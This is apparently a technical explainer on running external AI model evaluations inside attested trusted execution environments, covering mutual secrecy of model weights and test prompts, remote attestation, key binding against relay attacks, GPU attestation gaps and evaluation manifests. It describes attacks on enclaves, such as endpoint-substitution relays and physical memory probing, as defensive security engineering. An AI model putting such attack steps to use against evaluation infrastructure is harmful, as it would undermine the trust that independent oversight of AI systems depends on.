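# Running confidential AI model evaluations in attested trusted execution environments

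## Why neither side wants to hand over its secret, and what the enclave does about it

An AI model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator gives the model questions or tasks, collects the answers and scores them. In an external evaluation, the evaluator is a separate organisation from the provider that owns the model, such as a government AI safety institute, a non-profit laboratory or a benchmark consortium. Each side usually has a secret to protect. Most leading providers do not publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model. Many evaluators keep their questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

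A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the machine's owner and operating system cannot read. An enclave is one running instance of a TEE. Here the term also covers a whole virtual machine and its attached graphics processor (GPU). In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of the software it has loaded, so a distant party can check what an enclave is running before sending it anything. Since 2024, several groups have tried putting the evaluator's questions and the provider's model into one enclave, so that the test can run without either side reading the other's material.

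### The questions or the weights

An evaluator normally reaches a proprietary model through an API (application programming interface), sending text to the provider's servers and receiving text back. Those servers handle the text in readable form, so the provider can log it, and logged questions can end up in training data by design or by accident. In *Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by staff of Google, the privacy-software non-profit OpenMined and several evaluation bodies, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) doubt that trust, contracts and no-logging policies can rule out such accidents. They cite one study that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models, and another in which contamination inflated scores more as the amount of contamination and the size of the model grew. Neither result, as they report them, traces a leak to API logs.

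Some providers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to store nothing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that it is unclear whether external evaluators get this option, and that they may be unable to verify that the provider keeps the promise. Benchmark owners already withhold questions because of this doubt. For example, the makers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

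The evaluator could avoid all this by running the model on its own machines. This is easy with open-weight models, which anyone can download. With a proprietary model, the provider would have to send out the weights, a file that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would like to have, and that nobody can recall once it has leaked. Trask and colleagues know of no external evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the same work, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe the historical choice as one between the evaluator giving up its prompts and the provider giving up its weights.

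Sources differ somewhat on how much access providers will give evaluators. According to the abstract of *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, providers will not grant access to a model's internal computations because of the risk to trade secrets. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), writing for Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting, say in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that laboratories sometimes give trusted bodies such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute more than public access, though the level varies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, likewise find that external evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The providers' reluctance therefore seems to be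 a matter of degree, and an arrangement that lowers their risk could plausibly reduce it.

A privileged API key is a risky compromise because it is easy to copy. An API key is a secret string that lets a program call a model on the provider's servers and identifies the account to charge. For a test before release, the key may give access to a model that the public cannot reach, perhaps a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Evaluators want that version so they can measure the upper limit of a dangerous capability. Anyone who obtains the key can use the unprotected model for any purpose until the provider notices and cancels the key.

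### What each side wants to protect

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict formally. Let Iₘ be everything the model owner knows and Iₑ everything the evaluator knows. The owner wants to keep Pₘ, a part of Iₘ, from the evaluator, and the evaluator wants to keep Pₑ, a part of Iₑ, from the owner. The evaluator also needs Rₑ, a part of Iₘ, and the owner needs Rₘ, a part of Iₑ. A privacy problem exists if one side needs something the other wants to hide, meaning that Pₘ ∩ Rₑ or Pₑ ∩ Rₘ is non-empty. If both intersections are non-empty, the problem is mutual.

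The model owner wants to keep the weights secret, and also the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer) to the extent that someone could use them to reconstruct the model. The architecture, training methods, sampling procedures and training data are all commercially valuable, and the training data may also expose the owner to copyright claims. Details of the safeguards would help people get around them. Even the exact model version can be sensitive, because an owner might prefer to have one version tested and sell another.

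An evaluator may need much of that same list. Unless it knows which version it tested, it can conclude little about the product on sale. Access to the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word reduces the number of repeated runs needed for a reliable score, and some standard metrics require those probabilities. Inspecting activations can support stronger tests than reading answers does.

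The evaluator wants to protect its datasets and its methods. It may hide a dataset to avoid contamination, or because questions about weapons or cyberattacks can themselves contain hazardous information. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) adds that auditors could more feasibly operate as private businesses if they could treat their prompts as intellectual property. As for methods, Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the car's software recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed and engine running time, and adjusted the emission controls accordingly. An AI developer would hardly need such a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the system throughout.

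By comparison, the owner requires little from the evaluator, only assurance that it stays within the agreed bounds and handles what it receives securely. The owner does not require the questions themselves, but the obvious way to check on an evaluator is to watch what it does, which reveals them. If a machine could provide that assurance without letting the owner watch, most of Pₑ ∩ Rₘ would disappear. The evaluator's needs are harder to meet this way, because someone who wants to explore a model's internals wants to look at them. For a fixed test, though, it is enough that a program can use the weights while no person reads them.

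Bucknall and colleagues also consider two objections to evaluator secrecy. The first is that outsiders cannot judge the quality of a test they never see. They reply that a body could accredit evaluators, and that secrecy could vary with the sensitivity of the subject. The second is that providers know their models best. After an evaluation by ARC (now METR), Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about ARC's approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this point but think independence may still be worthwhile, even if evaluators have to rediscover some of what the provider already knows. The second objection seems stronger for open-ended probing, where expert hints save weeks, than for a fixed list of questions.

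### Escrow with a machine in place of the trusted person

In ordinary escrow, two parties who distrust each other leave something valuable with a third party, who releases it only on agreed conditions. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement for evaluations, in which a neutral intermediary sees everything and tells each side only what it is entitled to know. This needs no new technology, but the provider must give up some control over the process, and both sides must find someone they consider honest and unbiased.

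Escrow here means, more narrowly, that an attested machine holds the secret and uses it only for a program both parties have agreed on. No human intermediary ever has the secret in readable form.

Published work uses other names for this arrangement. Isaac and colleagues, and Trask and colleagues, call it double-blind evaluation. In *Attestable Audits*, a University of Cambridge design by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), the enclave also issues a signed certificate that ties the score to a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the model. Later users can then check that they are talking to the model the auditor tested. McCann-Sayles and Verma use the term "verifiable clean room" for a set-up in which parties that don't trust each other run an agreed workload, keep their inputs private and get cryptographic proof of what ran.

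An evaluation involves at least three parties. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models in enclaves, distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. In an evaluation, the model provider owns the model, the evaluator owns the data, and the service provider is the host, the cloud company that operates the physical machine. Everything also depends on the chip maker's hardware. One company can hold several of these roles. In the 2026 pilot with a Gemini model, Google was both model provider and host. Somebody also has to start the enclave and pay for it, and in the design by Trask and colleagues, the only privilege that party gains is the ability to switch it off.

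### How the hardware keeps the host out

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network but not during computation, because the processor has to multiply decrypted weights by decrypted inputs. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for models of current size. The data must therefore be readable while the processor uses it, and on a normal cloud server, the host's hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several customers) can read it then.

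A processor with TEE support closes that opening in hardware. Each time an enclave starts, the chip generates a new key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. The key stays in dedicated circuitry that no software can read, including the host's, so a technician who copied the memory would get ciphertext. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. The hardware also disables breakpoints, traces and other debugging tools that would let an operator follow the program step by step.

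Early TEEs such as Intel SGX protected a single process. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that they had little memory and required purpose-built software, which made them poorly suited to running a language model. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which most recent proposals use, protect a confidential virtual machine, a complete virtual computer with its own operating system. Common evaluation software can run on it with modest changes, but including a whole operating system in the protected area gives an attacker more to target than one small program would.

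Amazon's AWS Nitro Enclaves are also isolated virtual machines. They have no persistent storage, and their only connection to the outside is a predefined channel to the host. Amazon supplies both the isolating hardware and the hosting, so a user has to trust one company for both. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro without a GPU, and it produced text about a hundred times more slowly than an ordinary GPU server.

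Large models need GPUs, so the weights and the questions have to travel from the processor to a separate device, over a connection that the host could tap. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre chips have a confidential mode that protects this traffic. The processor's enclave decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU, which decrypts it on arrival. After that, the readable data sits only in the GPU's own memory, which the host cannot open, and the GPU switches off the performance counters that might leak information. Computation inside the GPU runs at close to normal speed, so most of the delay comes from the encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the total slowdown at about 5 to 7% for ordinary use of a model, although tools that force constant traffic between processor and GPU make it several times larger.

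Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, used an H100 in this mode for private chat, decrypting the user's messages only inside the enclave. There, one user wants protection from the host, whereas in an evaluation two users share the machine and want protection from each other. Memory encryption alone doesn't provide that, because it protects the program inside the enclave even if that program copies the questions to the provider.

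Trask and colleagues explain the missing step with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. They send in their balances only after both have checked, by remote attestation, that the enclave is running exactly this program. The enclave's isolation prevents the host from seeing the balances, and the agreed program gives the millionaires only the answer. An evaluation is more complicated because the model's code and the evaluator's code may also contain trade secrets, so neither side can read the whole program.

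### Weights inside, or only a key inside

There are two ways to build such an evaluation, and they protect the evaluator very differently. In the weights-inside arrangement, the model runs in the enclave with the test questions. In the key-inside arrangement, the enclave contains the evaluation program, the questions and an API key, and the model runs on the provider's own servers. The table applies when the hardware works, the provider's servers are ordinary ones, and the agreed program releases only scores.

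| | Weights inside | Key inside |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only the provider can read them | Only the provider can read them; they never leave its servers |
| API key | None needed | Only the provider, which issued it; the evaluator's program uses it unseen |
| Test questions | Only the evaluator | The evaluator, and the provider as each question arrives |
| Model's answers | Neither side | The provider |
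| Marking guide (data) | Only the evaluator | Only the evaluator |
| Scores | Whoever the parties agreed on | Whoever the parties agreed on |
| Which model answered | Attestation can cover the weights | The evaluator has the provider's word |

The host has no entry because it can read none of these in either arrangement, unless it is also the model provider.

When the enclave holds only an API key, the provider gets most of what it wants. The evaluator's employees cannot copy the key, and the provider can check that only the agreed program uses it. The evaluator keeps its marking guide secret and hides its questions from the host, but the provider sees the questions in plain text, as in any other API call. The provider could also answer with a different model from the one it later sells. Both problems would be smaller if the provider ran the model in an attested enclave on its own servers,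 which is in effect the weights-inside arrangement split across two machines.

Key-inside appeals to providers because they do not have to move their weights or serving software into an unfamiliar environment, which is a serious engineering job for the largest models. The three published designs named above (the double-blind evaluation, the attestable audit and the verifiable clean room) all put the weights inside the enclave, so their claims of mutual secrecy do not carry over to a test that places only a key there.

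### An invented example

In an invented example, a non-profit evaluator has written 1,200 secret prompts, a hundred in each of twelve categories of harm, with a marking guide that describes an unsafe answer to each. The number is realistic because the public demonstration set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, also has 1,200 prompts, and the full benchmark has over 24,000. A model provider wants an independent result for an unreleased model before it goes on sale. A third company, the host, rents out a server with a confidential virtual machine and a GPU in confidential mode. The evaluator and the provider agree that each will receive only twelve numbers, the share of unsafe answers in each category.

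If the provider agrees to weights-inside, it sends an encrypted copy of the model to the enclave, and the evaluator sends its encrypted prompts. The evaluator can then use the same 1,200 prompts on the provider's next model. If the provider offers only a key, the key works only for the unreleased model. The evaluator gets its twelve numbers either way, but with a key, all 1,200 prompts pass through the provider's servers, so a careful evaluator would not reuse them on that provider's models.

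## How remote attestation proves what is running

Before the evaluator in the example sends its 1,200 prompts, it needs evidence that the remote machine is running the agreed program in a real enclave. The model provider needs the same evidence before it sends its weights or its API key. The program's own word is not enough, because a dishonest program can give the same answer as an honest one. In remote attestation, a part of the chip provides the evidence by hashing the software before it runs and signing the hash with a key the software cannot access.

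### Measuring the software as it loads

A cryptographic hash turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one byte of the data gives an unrelated hash, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same one. An enclave loads several pieces of software in turn, so the hardware combines their hashes in a register, a small protected store that starts at zero. Each component changes the register by the same rule:

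new value = H(old value ‖ hash of component)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the hashes of the firmware, the operating system kernel and the evaluation program, the register finishes at

H(H(H(0 ‖ h₁) ‖ h₂) ‖ h₃)

Loading the same three components in another order gives a different result. Software can add hashes to the register but cannot set its value directly, so a malicious program cannot restore the expected value once its own hash has been added.

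*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer by staff of the vendor Confidential.ai, describes AMD's version of this chain. As the host loads the virtual machine into memory one page (a fixed-size block) at a time, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, hashes a record for each page. The record contains the running total, the hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions, so the same code at a different address gives a different measurement. The pages normally hold the firmware, the Linux kernel with its start-up options, a small initial file system and the processor's starting state. When loading ends, the total becomes the launch measurement and stays fixed. The measurement does not cover files that the machine later opens from a disk or code that it later downloads.

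Intel TDX stores measurements of software in several registers. According to CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test report by a security firm in Athens, one register records the virtual machine's firmware at launch, and another records the Intel module that keeps the virtual machine isolated. Four runtime registers accept further updates while the machine boots and runs, so each stage of the software can record the next. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues' *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for remote attestation that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) announced in January 2023, describes how such layers have to work. Each stage must hash the next one before starting it, and no stage may be able to alter what an earlier one recorded about it. A corrupted bootloader could record the hash of a clean kernel and then start a different kernel,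 but the bootloader's own hash, already in the register, would reveal the corruption. No earlier stage exists to confirm the first measurement, so it has to come from hardware or from code that nobody can easily modify.

A measurement is useful only to someone who knows what it should be. The evaluator and the provider can each compute the reference value beforehand by building the agreed software from source and hashing the result in the same way. Asad and colleagues warn that the builds must be identical byte for byte. A timestamp inside a program, or a library without a fixed version, is enough to change the hash. The model, test settings and questions are usually loaded after launch, so the parties need further steps to include them in the attestation.

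### The signed report

On AMD's chips, the running enclave requests an attestation report from the Secure Processor over an encrypted channel that the host cannot read or alter. The request includes 64 bytes, called the report data, which the enclave can set to any value. The Secure Processor signs and returns a report of about one kilobyte. The signature covers the launch measurement, the launch policy (including whether debugging is allowed), the firmware versions, the chip's identifier, other platform details and the report data.

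The signing key is derived from the chip's firmware versions and a secret that AMD fuses into the chip during manufacture. Every chip therefore has its own key, and a firmware update produces a new one. The derivation is one-way, so someone who learns the key for an old version cannot compute the key for a newer one. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for the individual chip's key. A verifier that already has AMD's root certificate can follow this chain from the report back to AMD.

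Intel's process has an extra step. The virtual machine first produces a local report that only the same physical machine can check. A "quoting enclave", a small Intel-signed program that runs outside the virtual machine, then turns this report into a signed quote that a remote party can check. Intel certifies the quoting enclave's key through another chain of certificates, which ends at Intel's root certificate.

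### The acceptance rule

The evaluator and the provider should each release a secret only if all six of these conditions hold:

- The signature on the report is valid, and its certificates lead to the chip maker's root certificate.
- The measurement equals a reference value.
- The firmware version is recent enough.
- Debugging is off.
- The report contains the right nonce, a random number that the verifier has just sent.
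- The report data contains the hash of the enclave's public key.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), a design for AI systems that help score grant applications, lists only three of these conditions: a valid signature, an expected measurement and a fresh nonce. Those three cover most of what an auditor needs to establish which software produced a score. A party about to send a secret also needs the other three, because each one blocks a way for someone else to read it.

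The verifier has to check the signature, because without that check an attacker could use any program, on ordinary hardware, to write a one-kilobyte file containing the expected measurement. It also has to hold its own copy of the root certificate, because if it downloads the root each time, whoever controls the network could send it a fake one. Finally, it has to check the manufacturer's list of revoked certificates, or it will keep accepting a key that someone has extracted from a chip.

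A valid signature shows only that the report came from a genuine chip. Anyone can rent a server with SEV-SNP, start a program that copies every prompt to an outside address, and get a correctly signed report for it. Comparing the measurement with the reference value rules this program out. AMD also offers an optional check at launch, in which the enclave's owner signs the expected measurement in advance and the chip won't start anything else. An evaluation can probably do without this check, because a wrong program that starts will still fail attestation and receive no secrets.

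The verifier checks the firmware version because a host could run an old one with a known vulnerability. The measurement covers the virtual machine but not the chip's firmware, so it would not reveal this. AMD's report lists firmware versions separately, and the verifier sets a minimum. It should apply that minimum to the version from which the signing key is derived, which can lag the running version for a while after an update. The newest report format also lists which protections against known attacks are active, because a machine with new firmware can still have a protection switched off.

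AMD's attestation report lists the launch policy in a separate field from the measurement. If the policy allows debugging, the host can use debugging commands to read the enclave's memory, even when the measurement, signature and firmware version are all correct.

The nonce prevents the host from replaying an old report. Without one, the host could return the machine to older firmware and hide this by presenting a report recorded months ago, when the firmware was current. A replayed report is less useful if it also contains the hash of a key, because the attacker needs the matching private key to read anything. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to nonces, signed timestamps and numbers that a central service broadcasts at intervals. However, many TEEs lack a trusted clock, and an attacker could delay the broadcasts. Birkholz and colleagues also note that a nonce shows only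 that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the number, and that the values in the report may date from start-up.

### The relay attack

The public-key condition is easy to overlook because the attack it prevents involves no forgery. The host can start a genuine enclave running the agreed program but answer the evaluator's connection from an ordinary server next to it.

1. The evaluator connects to the ordinary server and sends a nonce.
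2. The ordinary server passes the nonce to the enclave, which returns a valid report containing it.
3. The ordinary server forwards the report. The evaluator finds the signature, measurement, firmware version, debug setting and nonce all correct.
4. The evaluator sends its prompts through the connection it already has, which ends at the ordinary server. The host reads them, forwards them to the enclave and returns the enclave's genuine scores.

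The evaluator gets the right twelve numbers and has no sign that anything went wrong. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay. It defines disclosure as occurring when the client accepts the receiver and sends its request, and the attacker recovers the plaintext.

A normal website certificate doesn't prove that the server a client connects to is the attested enclave. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, confirms only that the server holds the key for a certain name, and the attestation report confirms only that an approved enclave exists. The host, or an intruder who has stolen the certificate's key, can therefore pass the TLS check with one machine and the attestation check with another.

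Key binding links the two checks. When the agreed program starts, it creates a key pair inside the enclave and keeps the private key there. It puts a hash of the public key into the report data, usually together with the nonce. The evaluator checks the public key it received against that hash and sends its prompts only over a connection secured with that key. The ordinary server cannot decrypt the prompts if it passes along the enclave's real key, and the hash will not match if it substitutes its own.

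Checking the key hash works only if the verifier also checks the measurement. The host could start a second enclave with a different program that requests a report for whatever key the host supplies. That report would have a genuine signature and a matching key hash, so the verifier could detect the substitution only from the wrong measurement.

Key binding also fails if the private key leaks. According to Gu and colleagues, one form of relay attack succeeds if the attacker can pass the service's identity check and has a copy of the private key bound to the report. The attacker needs only ordinary equipment, with no enclave. A fresh nonce does not prevent this, because the attacker can still ask the real enclave for a new report on the same key. Several existing designs use a single key both as the service's identity and as the key bound to the report, so stealing that key is enough to meet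 both conditions.

TLSLatch prevents an attacker with a stolen long-term key from reusing the enclave's attestation report for a connection of its own. It ties the report to a value that the server generates for one connection only, and client-side software holds back outgoing data until the report passes the check. In an implementation on Hygon CSV, a Chinese confidential-computing processor, small requests took 57 to 66% less time than with an existing gateway that wraps one encrypted connection inside another.

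Large services often avoid making a new report for every connection. *Don't Trust, Verify* (Gonzalez and Kolga, 2025) describes how Google does this in Confidential Space, its packaged enclave service. The enclave keeps one "binding key", whose fingerprint is in the attestation, and uses it to sign a value unique to each new connection. The paper's reasons for avoiding new reports include delay and Google's default limit of five attestations per second per project. Someone who copied the binding key could sign for their own connections, so the key must stay inside the enclave. An evaluation opens only a few connections. Biderman and colleagues measured 2 to 6 seconds for a combined CPU and GPU attestation at the start of each chat, which is a short delay in a test that may run for hours. A new report for each connection therefore seems the better choice for an evaluator.

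Companies that run many servers commonly end the TLS connection at a load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers and can read everything sent over the connection. To keep the data hidden from the load balancer, Google's method opens a second encrypted channel that runs inside the TLS connection and ends in the enclave. An evaluator whose TLS connection ends at a load balancer or similar equipment needs this inner channel, and needs to check that the attested key belongs to that channel.

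### Who does the checking

RFC 9334 names the parties in an attestation. The enclave is the *attester*, and it produces *evidence*. The *verifier* compares the evidence with reference values and issues an *attestation result*. The *relying party* uses that result to decide whether to act, for example by sending a secret. The chip maker is usually the *endorser*, because it certifies the signing key. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator and the model provider are both relying parties, and they may choose different verifiers. One organisation can hold several roles.

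Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to have the evidence checked. In the passport model, the enclave sends its report to an attestation service, which checks it and returns a signed token. The enclave can keep the token for a while and show it to several relying parties. In the background-check model, the enclave gives the report to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier to check. The relying party can also verify the report itself, on its own computer.

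The choice affects whom the relying party must trust. With a token, it sees a service's conclusion and may never look at the report. CENSUS warns that a client who accepts the token without checking it against the original quote has moved its trust from the hardware to the service. CENSUS had a practical reason for this warning, because it found a bug in Intel's attestation service during its tests. The bug was apparently an honest mistake, and CENSUS reported it to Intel.

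Gonzalez and Kolga point out that a malicious operator could copy a token from one enclave and present it from another machine. A client of Google's service therefore checks the token's signature and expiry date, the fingerprint of the binding key, the signature on the connection, the platform settings and the identity of the program. Google signs these tokens, so an evaluator that wants protection from Google, as host or model provider, would be relying on Google to check the enclave.

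The AI company Cohere offers a service that runs its models in enclaves, and the service's documentation, *Remote Attestation*, describes two ways to verify the enclaves. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's own computer sends a nonce, receives the raw report and checks it. On Intel machines, the enclave fetches a token from Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service, and the customer's program checks the token. The tokens expire after a few minutes. A customer who doubts Intel Trust Authority can ask Intel for evidence that the servers that issued a token were running unmodified code in enclaves, but checking that evidence also requires trusting Intel's keys.

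Tokens are very useful to a service with thousands of customers, because each customer only has to check one signature. An evaluation has two relying parties, each with a valuable secret and some reason for suspicion, so it would make sense for both to get the raw report and check it with software they choose themselves. They could still request a token to publish as a record that outsiders can verify later.

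### Adding the GPU

The processor's report does not cover the GPU, which has its own firmware, memory and signing key. NVIDIA's H100 produces a signed report on its configuration and firmware. An NVIDIA service compares the values in that report with those NVIDIA has published and returns the result as a token. The result should confirm that the GPU is in confidential mode and that its debugging functions are off. Cohere's customers rely on this service for the GPU even when they check the AMD report themselves.

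A CPU and a GPU can each produce a valid report without being connected to each other. The host could run a genuine enclave on the processor, connect it to an ordinary GPU, and answer the request for GPU evidence with a report from a confidential GPU in another machine. The evaluator would receive two valid reports, but the host could read the prompts and weights in the ordinary GPU's memory. Pairing a confidential GPU with a processor that has no enclave is just as unsafe, because the processor handles the readable text before it reaches the GPU.

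Birkholz and colleagues call a machine of this kind a composite device. Its lead attester, here the enclave on the processor, collects evidence from the other components and passes it to the verifier along with its own. The enclave's software includes the GPU driver, which sets up the encrypted session with the GPU, and a program that requests the GPU's report. If the processor's attestation covers both the driver and that program, the verifier has grounds to believe that the GPU report came from the device that will receive the data.

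The driver is a weak point in this chain. CENSUS found that the H100's report covers the GPU's firmware, including firmware that the driver loads into it, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the keys for the encrypted session while the GPU's report still correctly showed approved firmware. Evidence about the driver has to come from the processor's side, for example from a measured file system that detects any change to its files. Cohere's documentation lists "driver measurements" among the GPU evidence without explaining the term, which may mean the firmware that the driver loads.

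### What CENSUS found on Google Cloud

CENSUS tested whether a client could verify a processor and GPU on a commercial cloud as one system, and how much of the evidence an outsider could reproduce. It used early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors supporting TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It published the results in April 2025 and shared a first version with Google and Intel for comment.

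The basic processor attestation worked. CENSUS verified the quotes with both Intel Trust Authority and its own check of the certificates and registers, and found that the certificate chain matched Intel's description. It also built an Ubuntu system image, calculated the expected values of some registers, and compared them with a live quote. The runtime register for the kernel image matched. Two registers stayed at zero, as CENSUS expected for a system that starts without a separate bootloader. It did not calculate the remaining runtime register, which varies more and is harder to predict.

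Attesting the processor and the GPU together was less straightforward. Intel Trust Authority had a method for this, but compatibility problems kept it from working on Google Cloud, so CENSUS wrote its own sequence. A server in the enclave created a certificate, and the processor's quote contained the client's nonce and the certificate's hash. The client checked the quote, then opened an encrypted connection to the server and confirmed that its certificate matched the hash in the quote. Over this connection, the server ran the GPU attestation and returned NVIDIA's token. The client uploaded its workload only after checking the token.

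The sequence binds the GPU result to the enclave, but it has a weakness in that the server, rather than the client, generated the nonce for the GPU report. The client therefore relied on the server's code to obtain a new report instead of reusing an old one. That is reasonable if the client has measured and inspected the server's code, which the whole arrangement already requires.

CENSUS's other findings mostly concern parts that nobody outside the vendors can inspect:

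- Google supplied a tool for reproducing the measurement of the virtual machine's firmware, but not the firmware's full source code. A customer could confirm that it was Google's firmware without knowing what it did.
- CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the same hash. Intel offered no equivalent for the TDX module, so its measurement was a number that customers had to take on trust.
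- Intel can derive the private key that certifies each machine's attestation key. In principle it could sign a false quote that passes every check. CENSUS considers this unlikely.
- After each reboot, the enclave had to set the GPU to a "ready" state before it would accept work, but the attestation report did not show this state.
- CENSUS could not divide one GPU among several isolated users, and did not establish why.

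It is unclear whether Google and Intel have since fixed the combined attestation. Gonzalez and Kolga wrote in December 2025 that GPUs were available in Confidential Space, but their description of the token doesn't mention evidence from the GPU. Cohere's documentation describes Intel Trust Authority checking processor and GPU evidence together, which suggests that the method works somewhere, but it doesn't name the cloud, so the check may still fail on Google's. It is also unclear whether the firmware is still closed and whether the gap in driver coverage remains. An evaluator planning to use these machines would have to test the combined check again.

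### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation identifies the software that is running but doesn't show whether it is safe, even if the hardware has no flaws and the verifier applies every condition. Asad and colleagues give the example of a system image with a hidden back door. The chip measures the image correctly, and the report is valid. Someone still has to read the source code and decide whether to put its measurement on the approved list. If the code is secret, the parties know only that a particular file is running. Biderman and colleagues had this problem with their private chat system on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The virtual machine included closed-source code from Microsoft, so users still had to trust Microsoft, which the enclave was meant to shut out.

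The same limit applies to the evaluation's result. Bicakci stresses that attestation can confirm which model and scoring rules an assessment used, but not that the assessment was fair or correct. A test with ambiguous questions or a faulty marking guide would produce as valid an attestation report as a good test. Attestation can help an outsider establish that the twelve scores came from the agreed procedure, but people who know about testing have to judge whether that procedure measures the model's safety.

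Attestation also mainly describes how the enclave started. If an attacker exploits a bug in the evaluation program an hour later, the launch measurement does not change. An attacker who gets in before the enclave requests its report could even put their own public key in the report and so pass the key-binding check. Birkholz and colleagues add that a machine's state can always change right after it produces its evidence.

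Repeating the attestation does not reliably show whether the software has changed since launch. Cohere says that its regular renewals reflect the environment's current state. This is true of some fields, such as the current firmware version and active protections in a new AMD report, but the launch measurement is the same value with a new signature. Intel's runtime registers can record later events, but only those that the software is set up to record, and an exploited program is unlikely to record the exploit. The practical defence is to limit how the enclave can change after launch, by using a small program with no remote login and no way to load new code.

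Finally, a report does not show where the machine is or who has physical access to it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that this has become important because researchers showed in 2025 that a person who can open a server and insert a device next to its memory can extract secrets from current enclaves. An attacker with such a server at home could run the agreed program on it, obtain a genuine report with the expected chip, measurement and key, and claim that the machine is in a well-guarded data centre.

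Several schemes add evidence about who controls the machine. AMD can give registered cloud companies a special signing key, so that the certificate identifies the company. Intel lets a machine's owner sign a statement containing the machine's identifier. Sakurai's TEE Anchor takes a similar approach for processors from several makers. An organisation issues a certificate for each chip it manages, and the verifier checks that the certificate and the report refer to the same chip. In a prototype, this extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Another proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance, links the enclave's report to a virtual security chip that is certified by the cloud company and runs on the host, outside the enclave. Some variants also use a physical security chip in the server, and all versions require the verifier to trust an additional component.

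These certificates identify the organisation that holds a machine but not the building it is in. They are reliable only if the organisation guards its machines and revokes a machine's certificate when it sells that machine, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own hardware. In the invented example, a certificate from the independent host would show that neither the evaluator nor the provider holds the machine. If the model provider were also the host, as Google was in the 2026 pilot, the same certificate would confirm that the provider has physical access to the machine holding the evaluator's prompts.

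## How the attestation is made to cover the whole evaluation

The launch measurement identifies the software that an enclave started with, but a score also depends on how the model is configured, prompted and scored. Schnabl and colleagues tested a small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A version compressed to 4 bits per weight scored 51.4%, or 57.4% when answers that the scoring program could not read were left out. The uncompressed model, which also ran with a different context length, scored 58.9%, and they quote 66.7% for prompts with five worked examples. Someone could therefore raise the score by about 15 points without changing the questions. If the evaluation program reads these settings from a file after launch, the launch measurement is the same whichever settings are used.

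The inputs to fix are the weights and their numerical precision, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model processes), the system prompt, the questions, the sampling settings, the number of attempts, the grader, and the rule that turns grades into a score.

### The evaluation manifest

The parties can build an input into the system image so that the launch measurement covers it. This suits the evaluation program, the software that runs the model and the GPU driver, which both sides want to check anyway. It does not suit secret files, because anyone who calculates the reference value needs a copy of everything in the image. The evaluator, for example, would need a copy of the model weights to check them.

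If files are secret or very large, the measured program can hash them as it loads them. It hashes each file in protected memory and then uses that same copy. The launch measurement covers the hashing code, so a verifier who accepts the measurement can also trust the hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design for running a language model on several parties' private inputs, in which code in the enclave hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the hash for every later answer.

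Before the run, both parties can sign a manifest that lists small settings, such as the sampling temperature, in plain text and gives the expected hash of each secret file. The program compares what it receives with the manifest and stops if anything differs.

The attestation must also cover the manifest, but the report data can hold only 64 bytes. The program therefore hashes the manifest, hashes the result together with the nonce and its public key, and puts this last hash in the report data. A verifier that knows all three values can repeat the calculation. After the run, the program requests a second report that covers the manifest's hash and a hash of the scores. Without this second report, someone could attach different scores to a genuine record.

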